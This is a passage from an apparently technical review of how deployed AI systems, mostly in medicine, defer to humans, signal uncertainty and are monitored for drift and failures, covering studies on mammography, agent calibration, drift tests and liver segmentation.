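If the inputs change, the argument about ranks no longer holds. In fog, the classifier might assign the right label a probability of at least 45% on only half the photographs, so the sets would contain the right label half the time. The procedure would not reveal this without new labels.

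Any fixed threshold can fail in this way. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on Google's mammography system, which ran silently alongside normal care at 12 sites in London in 2023. The researchers had chosen its threshold by a different method, using data from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for more tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the researchers chose a new threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new data, so the system still ranked the images as well as before and only the threshold had become unsuitable.

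### Learning to defer

A rule based only on the system's confidence ignores how well the person who receives the case will do. Learning to defer takes both into account. Let p be the system's chance of being right on an input, q the person's chance, and r the cost of the person's time. With the same gains and losses as before, the system should refer the input if:

(1 + c)(q − p) > r

With c = 4 and r = 0.5, referral is worthwhile only if the person is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the system to be right. If the system has an 85% chance of being right and the person 97%, the case should go to the person. If the system has a 60% chance and the person 55%, referral makes things worse, even though the system is very unsure. It might then be better to gather more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests medical language models that can decide, ask for missing evidence,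 or defer to a clinician. It warns that inappropriate deferral could delay care or add to clinicians' workload, and notes that there are no clinically validated labels for when deferral is appropriate.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who showed in 2020 how to learn the prediction and the decision to defer together. A model can also defer to another program, even one that isn't better overall. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) paired BERT, a small language model trained for each task, with a large general-purpose one. On one set of medical texts, BERT had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.91 and the large model 0.77, but sending selected texts to the large model still improved the result. On another set, where the large model was better than BERT and scored 0.97 alone,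 the pair scored 0.98 by sending it 17% of the texts.

Estimating q is difficult. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the training examples record the experts' answers and that the mix of cases doesn't change during deployment. It notes that missing records, changes in the experts' behaviour and limits on their availability would require a different model. A hospital that replaces its radiologists' software or changes its staff may therefore have to collect new data.

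### CoDoC and later clinical systems

The best-known clinical example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) proposed for a hypothetical medical setting. CoDoC used past cases, each with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct diagnosis, to learn at which scores to rely on the AI and at which to rely on the clinicians. On past UK breast screening cases, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, with the same rate of missed cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

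*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applied the same idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI was better at recognising early scarring. A decision model that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

Other researchers have used simpler rules that don't model the radiologist. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past mammograms. The AI decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of the examinations, with almost no change in cancers found (6.6 per 1,000 instead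 of 6.7) or women recalled (23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9). Its AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations where it was certain and 0.87 on the others, so its uncertainty did identify harder cases. But younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so radiologists were more likely to have to read their mammograms.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a prospective Spanish trial of a related arrangement with 31,301 women. The AI classified low-risk examinations as normal without a human reader, and radiologists read the rest with its help. The radiologists' workload fell by 64%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. However, recalls rose by 15%, and the trial could not show that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one on that measure.

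### How people respond to warnings

A referral or warning helps only if the person who receives it makes a better decision as a result. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions using an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, while the others saw it as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on individual words.

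None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The group with no display was right 66% of the time, and the other three 62% to 65%. Word highlighting increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. In all four groups, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

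Part of the explanation may be that the AI was overconfident, as Villavicencio and colleagues suggest. They deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a more accurate warning. Even an accurate warning may not help if people struggle with the same cases as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions for this reason. In the notation of learning to defer, q was low whenever p was low. The paper also describes evidence that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers overall without making their decisions more accurate.

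People can also rely too much on answers that come with no warning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the researchers chose an AI that nearly always answered them wrongly. In one experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. When the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%.

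In some versions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. This makes c equal to 1, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In the experiment that also measured confidence, paid participants with access to the AI reported average confidence of 74%, were right 17% of the time, and declined only 2% of the time. They therefore lost more than six cents per question on average. Payment made people consult the AI somewhat less but did little to restore their willingness to decline.

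These experiments varied access to advice and payment, not warnings, and the AI was far less accurate than a system anyone would deploy. They don't show whether a warning on some answers makes people trust the others more. If it does, people may stop looking for the failures a detector misses, such as the two among the 884 unflagged inputs in the example above.

Frequent warnings can themselves cause harm. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, a review of earlier research, reports that interruptions, including AI alerts, fragment doctors' work, lead them to find ways around the system, and contribute to clinical errors. The review doesn't establish how many false alarms people will tolerate before they start to ignore real ones.

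The extra work may also fall on only a few people. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of the two human readers of each mammogram with the AI. Total reading time fell by 32%, but the number of cases needing arbitration, usually because the readers disagreed, rose by 60%. Some screening services let radiographers do initial readings but not arbitrate, so their more specialised staff would have more to do even as the total workload fell.

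## Detecting trouble over long tasks and changing conditions

The diagnostics described so far check one input or one answer at a time. They can miss failures in an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a search engine, because a run can fail even if each step looks reasonable. They can also miss gradual changes in inputs. For example, a hospital may receive more and more patients over 80, although no single 85-year-old is unusual.

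### From single steps to a whole task

Suppose an agent has to complete two steps, each of which succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, and a failure at either step ruins the run. If the agent states 90% confidence at each step, its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. But how often it completes the task depends on how the failures fall:

| Failures at the two steps | Runs with a failure | Runs that succeed |
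|---|---|---|
| Always in the same runs | 10 | 90 |
| Independent of each other | 19 | 81 |
| Never in the same run | 20 | 80 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two steps and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have correlation ρ, both succeed with probability 0.81 + 0.09ρ. The range of possible success rates widens quickly with more steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds in 12% of runs when failures are independent, but depending on how failures are related, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

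Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives the success rate of the whole run only if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. If that chance is always 99%, a 50-step run succeeds 61% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the agent can't repair a mistake.

Lin and colleagues found that errors tended to fall in the same runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They counted a step as correct if a planning program found that it didn't lengthen the remaining route to the goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, 62% of runs had no error in the first 20 steps, compared with the 49% expected from multiplying the average success rates of those steps, as if errors were independent. Over 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%.

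Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can also overestimate its chance of getting every step right. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four steps but is right 85% of the time, the product is 81%, but its actual chance of getting all four right is 52% if the steps are independent. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where they separated the causes, overconfidence at single steps contributed about ten times as much to the error as dependence between steps.

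### Forecasts during a run

An agent can instead estimate, after every step, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues collected such forecasts from four models and compared them with the final outcomes. Two models answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, and the other two worked on ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, the gap is the average forecast minus the success rate, counting only runs that reached those steps.

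| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in a run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most of the runs still going near the limit will fail. The models did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this.

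Averaging over all steps can hide calibration errors at individual steps. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success, but runs succeed 80% of the time when the forecast is made at an early step and only 40% of the time when it is made at a late step. With equal numbers of early and late forecasts, the overall calibration error is zero. Similarly, Qwen2.5-32B had an overall calibration error of 0.125, but its gap went from −0.17 at the first step to +0.32 at the sixth. Adjusting all the forecasts with a single correction curve reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

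The forecasts were not consistently better than a baseline that used only the step number. On the household tasks, the step number separated successful from failed runs with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while the agents' forecasts reached 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because it tended to give failed runs higher chances of success. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, since most runs were too short for the step number to be useful, but the forecasts were much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference in ranking was too small to be conclusive.

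The calibration comparison favours the baseline, because the researchers fitted the baseline to past runs but left the agents' forecasts unadjusted. Fitting the agents' forecasts as well did not fix the ranking. Llama's corrected forecasts had almost no calibration error, but only because they were all close to the average success rate. The evidence on long tasks also comes from two small models, so leading models may do better.

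Warnings have to come early to be useful. In the household runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. The agents' average confidence in the mistaken action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo their errors.

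### Errors that come from outside the model

Some of an agent's uncertainty comes from its tools and surroundings. Suppose a booking service returns yesterday's price in the usual format. The agent has no reason to doubt it, and if it answers the user's question ten times, it will probably give the same outdated price each time. Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples can therefore all indicate high confidence in a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues also list unreliable software interfaces, contradictory search results and surroundings the agent can only partly observe as sources of uncertainty. Outside checks, such as repeating the request or consulting another source, can catch these problems.

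In a group of agents, one agent may also accept another's confident claim without knowing its source, and so adopt any errors in it.

The chance of failure alone doesn't settle whether a person should step in. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing two outcomes:

benefit of stepping in = expected value if someone steps in − expected value if the agent continues

Suppose two agents each have a 30% chance of failing. One is about to open what may be the wrong file, which is easy to undo. The other is about to send an email that may go to the wrong person. Stopping the second agent is much more valuable, but only before it sends the email.

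### Testing a window of recent inputs

Gradual change requires a comparison between groups of inputs. A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference sample from a period when the system worked well. For a single number, such as a laboratory value or a model's confidence, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

1. Take n reference values and the latest m values.
2. For every possible value v, compute the share of each sample that is at or below v.
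3. Find D, the largest difference between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if D is greater than 1.36 × √((n + m) / (nm)). If nothing has changed, this happens about 5% of the time.

With 1,000 reference values and 200 recent ones, the limit is 0.105. If 50% of the reference values are at or below 1.5 but only 35% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.15 and the test raises an alarm. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) applied this test to a hospital model. Two blood measurements, lactate and albumin, differed significantly from the training data in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but not in 2023.

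The test assumes that the values in each sample are independent. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the same assumption and leaves dependence over time to later work. But 200 readings from ten patients carry much less information than 200 readings from 200 patients, so the test would raise too many alarms.

A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. With 100,000 values in each sample, the limit for significance is only 0.006. If engineers test 48 inputs separately at the 5% level, they should expect two or three false alarms each time they run the tests.

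### Checking continuously

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test, applied repeatedly, will eventually raise an alarm about a stable model. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and engineers run it on new data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in monitoring a language model that grades other models' answers. A standard rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another, compared with about 3% for a test designed for continuous checking. The second test still detected 83% to 100% of changes, depending on their kind.

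Many tests of this kind work by betting:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Give each new input a score, and rank it among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Before seeing the rank, choose a bet that is fair if nothing has changed. For example, multiply the wealth by 1.5 if the score lands in the upper half and by 0.5 if it lands in the lower half.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

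Fair bets don't increase wealth on average, so the chance that it ever grows 20-fold is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. If a change at the start puts 90% of new scores in the upper half, the wealth typically takes about ten inputs to grow 20-fold.

The bet in this example takes longer to detect a change that comes later. After 100 unchanged inputs, it has typically lost nearly all its wealth, and it then needs about 60 inputs to detect the same change. This delay matters because, as *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) notes, systems usually work normally for a long time before something shifts. One remedy is to divide the initial wealth among bets that start at different times.

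Ranking each score among all earlier ones also delays detection. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that scores from after the change enter the comparison and make later ones look less unusual. Its method instead compares new scores with a fixed reference sample.

The rank-based test above assumes that the order of the inputs carries no information when nothing is wrong. Daily routines can violate this assumption. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of worsening tetanus in a Vietnamese hospital. The model gave a probability of at least 90% in 40% of its night-time alerts but only 15% of its daytime ones. A monitor that doesn't account for the time of day could flag this difference as a change in the patients.

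### Estimating accuracy without labels

A change in the inputs doesn't show how many more mistakes the system is making. Engineers have two main ways to estimate this without new labels, and both require labeled examples from an earlier period.

One method estimates the model's accuracy on new inputs by averaging its confidence. Engineers calibrate the confidence on the old examples before taking the average. If 600 new inputs have a calibrated confidence of 95% and 400 have 70%, the estimated accuracy is 85%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate each class separately because raw confidence tends to be too high, often more so when some classes are much rarer than others.

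This method assumes that the calibration still holds for the new inputs. Like temperature scaling, it can't detect a fall in accuracy if the inputs get harder but the model's confidence stays the same.

Importance weighting uses the old examples directly. It gives more weight to those that resemble the current inputs:

estimated accuracy = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = p_new(xᵢ) / p_old(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the system got old example i right and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of the old images show daytime scenes, on which the system is 95% accurate, and 20% show night scenes, on which it is 70% accurate. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If night scenes now make up 60% of the inputs, each old night image gets a weight of 3 and each old day image a weight of 0.5, so the estimated accuracy falls to 80%.

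*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that importance weighting assumes the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), hasn't changed. It also requires old examples of every kind of input that now arrives. If the old data contained no night images, no weighting could show how well the system handles them.

### Harmless shifts and hidden failures

A real shift in the inputs may do almost no harm. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care. In March 2023 it switched to a new kit for measuring LDH, an enzyme in the blood, and its monitoring system detected the shift in mid-2023. Noori and colleagues report that researchers reran the model with and without a correction. Eighteen months after the switch, the uncorrected values changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1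 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. The effect could have been much larger if the model had relied more on LDH.

Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same if p(y|x) changes, which many researchers call concept drift. Suppose a model predicts missed appointments from the patient's history and the details of the booking, and a storm then closes the roads. The patients and bookings are the same as on any other day, but more patients miss their appointments. A test on the inputs would not detect this change, and importance weighting assumes that p(y|x) stays the same.

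Noori and colleagues found a pattern like this at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They studied 2.9 million predictions of missed appointments for 791,319 patients between May and December 2025. The model's 22 inputs describe the appointment and the patient's history. During severe weather, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points from its usual 18.8%. The AUROC, which was only 0.646 on other days, fell by as much as 0.084.

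Some monitors therefore track errors directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets to test whether a system's error rate has exceeded a chosen limit, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also aims to raise alarms only about shifts that worsen performance. These methods avoid alarms about harmless changes, but they need the correct answers for at least some inputs from the current period.

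### What monitoring found in hospitals

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table shows two measures for each system. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means predicted risks are too extreme. A slope of 0.71, taken alone, means a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 83%.

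| System | AUROC: before deployment, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before deployment, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

For Systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the fall in AUROC was still within the margin of error. A team watching only AUROC would have noticed the problem later. System D, by contrast, had a larger early fall in AUROC.

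Worsening calibration was associated much more with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patient demographics. Staff can measure missing and late data immediately, without knowing any outcomes. But the study is observational, so it can't show that missing or late data caused the decline.

Old data caused a more dangerous failure in Bern, where a model warns intensive-care staff of circulatory failure. Noori and colleagues found that, among patients who did deteriorate within eight hours, the model's average predicted risk fell from 18% to 1% as the time since their last lactate test grew from under 2 hours to over 22 hours. Staff could easily have mistaken the falling score for good news. Earlier tests had found only a minor effect because they left out periods with missing measurements.

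Simple counts can reveal failures that a drift test would miss. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team monitors 17 radiology programs at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, among other methods, to look for changes in patients and scanner settings. When two of the programs stopped receiving scans, the team noticed because the weekly run counts had fallen to zero. One of the two had stopped because someone had changed the description attached to the images.

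### Getting the labels

How easy it is to get labels depends on the task. Hospitals already record missed appointments. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes took one to three days for System A but two to eight weeks for System C. In Vietnam, a study clinician was assigned to assess patients after each alert from the tetanus model, and clinicians annotated 1,105 of the 3,406 alerts as they arrived. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists already correct the outlines that some of the programs draw on scans, and for three programs the team keeps the corrected outlines and compares them with the originals.

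*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of treatment. For three months in 2025, it ran silently on 884 new notes and made 36 judgments about each. Measured against human review, it did worse on these notes than on older ones. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients.

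Part of this work can be automated. *Anna*, a platform for veterinary records, collects final diagnoses at regular intervals, such as every six months, and has GPT-4o compare them with the earlier predictions. An expert reviews the disagreements, and people also check a sample of GPT-4o's judgments.

A small sample may be enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. With 200 randomly chosen labels and a true accuracy of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 75% would be obvious but a fall to 87% would not. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 900 labels. The sample has to include inputs the system didn't flag, because otherwise you can't estimate how many failures the system misses.

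The recorded outcome may not be the right label if staff acted on the prediction. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains that clinicians may prevent the outcome a model predicted. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment saves 60 of them. The records will then show 60 apparent false alarms, and the model will look worse the more successfully staff use it.

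## Results in medical imaging

A radiologist can judge an AI system's outline of a liver by looking at it, without waiting for an outcome that treatment may change. This makes outlining organs a good task for testing whether diagnostics catch a deployed system's real failures. Many medical imaging studies instead test diagnostics on outliers that the researchers chose or made.

### Catching failures of a deployed liver model

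*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six diagnostics on a model already in use at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The model outlines the liver on CT scans, which helps doctors measure the organ's volume and plan surgery. The researchers set each diagnostic's threshold on scans from 400 patients. They then tested the diagnostics on 400 other patients from their internal database and on 100 external patients, whose scans came from 69 sites in 7 countries.

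Three readers rated every test outline from 1 to 5. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of them thought it needed major editing, meaning changes to 10% or more of the liver slices. There were 13 failures among the internal scans and 5 among the external ones. Most often, the model had left out part of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures involved large cysts, widespread tumours or a distended stomach.

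The best diagnostic compares outlines from five versions of the model, each trained on a different four-fifths of 2,840 scans. The deployed system already runs all five and combines their results, so the comparison adds little computation. An older method compares the volumes of two outlines A and B:

volume agreement = 2 × shared volume / (volume of A + volume of B)

Bennett and colleagues compare the surfaces instead:

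surface agreement = (points on A within 2 mm of B + points on B within 2 mm of A) / all points on both surfaces

Suppose one version outlines a liver of 1,500 ml and another misses 30 ml at the tip of the left lobe. Their volume agreement is 2 × 1,470 / 2,970 = 0.99. If 600 of the larger outline's 10,000 surface points are far from the smaller outline, and 100 of the smaller outline's 9,600 points are far from the larger one, the surface agreement is 18,900 / 19,600 = 0.96. The missing tip lowers the surface measure more, and that measure is also closer to what a radiologist would have to correct. The diagnostic averages the agreement over all ten pairs of versions and flags the scan if the average is below about 99.7%.

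| Diagnostic | AUROC, internal | Sensitivity, internal | Specificity, internal | AUROC, external | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface agreement | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Volume agreement | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
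| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The three diagnostics that compare versions of the model did much better than the three that use only its confidence. However, in one scan with widespread tumours, a map of softmax uncertainty highlighted the areas the model had missed. A single score for the whole scan may dilute such a local signal.

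The surface method flagged all 13 failures among the internal scans, along with about 46 scans without failures, so 22% of its warnings were correct. That may be acceptable, because a person who reviewed those 59 scans would have found every failure without looking at the other 341.

On the external scans, the method's specificity fell from 0.88 to 0.77, and it flagged about 22 of the 95 scans that the model had outlined well. Readers rated the model's external outlines about as highly as its internal ones (4.49 and 4.47 on average), although the external scans came from 31 scanner models instead of 10 and typically had thinner slices. The method still ranked the scans almost perfectly, with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. Some cutoff for average agreement below 99.7% would therefore have caught all five failures with very few false alarms, but a hospital can't find that cutoff until it has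 some labeled failures of its own. Google's mammography system had a similar problem with its old threshold in London.

Before sampling, the researchers kept only scans labeled as liver scans and removed any that were of poor quality or showed only part of the liver. The results therefore cover failures on suitable inputs, but not other problems that could arise in use, such as scans of the wrong body part.

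### What 13 failures can show

A diagnostic that catches 13 failures out of 13 may still miss others. If its true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of catching all 13 is *s*¹³, which is 25% for a diagnostic that misses one failure in ten and 2.4% for one that misses one in four. A standard 95% confidence interval excludes values of *s* that would make a perfect result less than 2.5% likely, so it runs from about 75% to 100%. For five failures out of five, it runs from 48% to 100%.

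Bennett and colleagues report an interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for both. They computed it by bootstrapping, drawing 2,000 new samples at random from the same scans and recalculating the sensitivity each time. Because the method caught every failure in the original data, it also caught every failure in every new sample. The interval therefore doesn't show how common missed failures are elsewhere. Likewise, the energy score's external sensitivity has an interval of 0.00 to 0.00, although missing five out of five failures is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to 52%.

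The evidence about accepted scans is stronger because there are more of them. None of the 341 internal scans that the surface method accepted was a failure, so the true failure rate among such scans is probably no higher than about 1%. The rate among all internal scans was 3%.

The two test sets contained only 18 failures between them, which also makes it hard to rank the best methods. Surface agreement caught all 18, volume agreement 16 and ensemble uncertainty 15, but Bennett and colleagues found that these differences could easily be due to chance. The gap between surface agreement and the confidence scores is much more convincing, since maximum softmax caught 9 and energy 4.

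The number of failures also depends on who rates the scans. One radiologist labeled the 400 scans used to set the thresholds and counted 52 failures (13%). The same radiologist rated 10% of the internal test scans, or about 40, as failures. Only 13 were failures by majority vote of the three readers, so the other two overruled the radiologist on at least 27 scans.

The surface method did much worse on the 52 failures the radiologist identified than on the internal test scans. The researchers chose the threshold that maximized sensitivity plus specificity, which gave a total of 1.64 (for example, 76% sensitivity and 88% specificity), compared with 1.88 on the internal test scans. One likely reason is that the radiologist counted milder errors, on which the five versions of the model disagree less. A hospital that wants to catch those errors too should expect results closer to 1.64.

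To show that sensitivity is at least 95%, a test would need to include about 72 failures, all of them detected. At the internal failure rate, readers would have to check about 2,200 scans to find that many. Bennett and colleagues say that finding failures by hand is impractical at scale, and that a hospital may have to repeat the work each time someone updates the model.

### Tests with chosen outliers

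When failures are scarce, researchers can collect images that a model shouldn't be able to handle. Woodland, Altaie and colleagues (2025) did this for liver scans in *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*. They trained an image generator on 136,908 slices from ordinary abdominal CT scans. For each new slice, a program adjusts the generator's input over 1,000 steps to reproduce the slice as closely as possible. The generator can only produce what it has learned, so a large difference between the slice and its reproduction suggests that the slice contains something unfamiliar.

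| Unusual slices | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Brain | 1.00 |
| Other head and neck | 0.96 |
| Lung | 0.94 |
| Female pelvis | 0.90 |
| Abdomen with surgical needles | 0.69 |
| Abdomen with ascites (fluid build-up) | 0.67 |

Scans of other body parts raise the average considerably, to 0.86, but a hospital could often detect those from the label on the scan. The last two rows, needles and ascites, matter more. Woodland and colleagues chose them because an earlier liver model had failed on scans with ascites and metal stents, and the generator detected them worst.

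The outliers were real images, but the researchers selected slices that clearly showed the unusual feature. They did not test whether a liver model failed on those slices, so the study measures how well the method detects these anomalies, not model failures.

The method's main advantage is that it can show where the problem is. The square with the largest difference, covering one-sixteenth of the slice, contained the needle or its artifacts in 70% of cases and ascites in 93%. But the generator also performed poorly on some ordinary features, such as the spine and ribs, and the researchers say the current version isn't ready for clinical use.

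In a second test, on chest X-rays, the method was better at detecting additions than omissions. It detected artificially sharpened edges with an AUROC of 0.98, but its AUROC for images with no anatomy was only 0.63. Six of those 13 images were completely black, and the generator could reproduce them easily.

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUECAM, a system built around a classifier that distinguishes two types of lung cancer in microscope slides of tumours. TRUECAM changes the classifier's layers so that images that look different keep different features, which an ordinary classifier doesn't ensure. It also adds a final layer whose uncertainty grows as inputs get further from the training data. The system discards uninformative parts of each slide and uses conformal prediction to output one or both cancer types.

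The researchers used 218 slides of normal lung tissue, taken from near a tumour, to test whether TRUECAM recognises slides outside its scope. A laboratory could submit such a slide by mistake, and either cancer label would be wrong. TRUECAM separated these slides from cancer slides with an AUROC of 0.960, even though normal lung tissue resembles the cancer slides in many ways. An earlier version of the study, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), used 698 slides of cancers from other organs.

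Even so, at the threshold that caught 98% of the normal slides, TRUECAM wrongly excluded 13.1% of the cancer slides. If 10 slides in 1,000 were normal, it would exclude about 130 cancer slides to catch those 10.

The conformal method was meant to guarantee that 95% of the label sets contained the right answer. When half the slides were normal and none were excluded, only 47.7% of the sets did, because no label could be right for a normal slide. Excluding the slides that TRUECAM flagged raised the figure to 93.1%. The researchers caution that a threshold chosen on one set of outliers may not work on others that appear in use.

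The best score again depended on the model. With the classifier described so far, a score based on the predicted probabilities reached 0.960, compared with 0.910 for the new layer's uncertainty. With CONCH, a large model pretrained on many kinds of tissue, the uncertainty did better, reaching 0.993 compared with 0.854 for the probability-based score.

The researchers chose the normal slides to serve as outliers, but they also measured errors on cancer slides. In a test on 89 patients, the original classifier got 14 wrong. TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients and got fewer than 4 of the rest wrong. Part of this gain came from better classification, which had reduced the errors to about nine before any abstention. The patients' slides came from existing collections, and the researchers have not yet tested how pathologists would respond when TRUECAM abstains.

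### Do the methods carry over to patient records?

Several of these diagnostics depend on features of image classifiers. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (2026) points out that a model that predicts a quantity or a survival time has no category probabilities or logits to use as a score. Models that do have them can make the same kind of mistake as image classifiers. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) warns that programs that identify tumours from chemical marks on DNA can confidently name a known type when the tumour belongs to a type absent from their training data.

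*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that three Dutch hospitals use when deciding whether a patient can leave intensive care. The model estimates the risk that the patient will return or die within seven days. The researchers trained a separate version on each hospital's records, using 44,837 patients in total, and tested each version at the other hospitals. They also trained a network to compress and reconstruct each hospital's records, and used its reconstruction error to score how unfamiliar a patient was. This applies the same idea as the image generator to measurements such as blood pressure and albumin.

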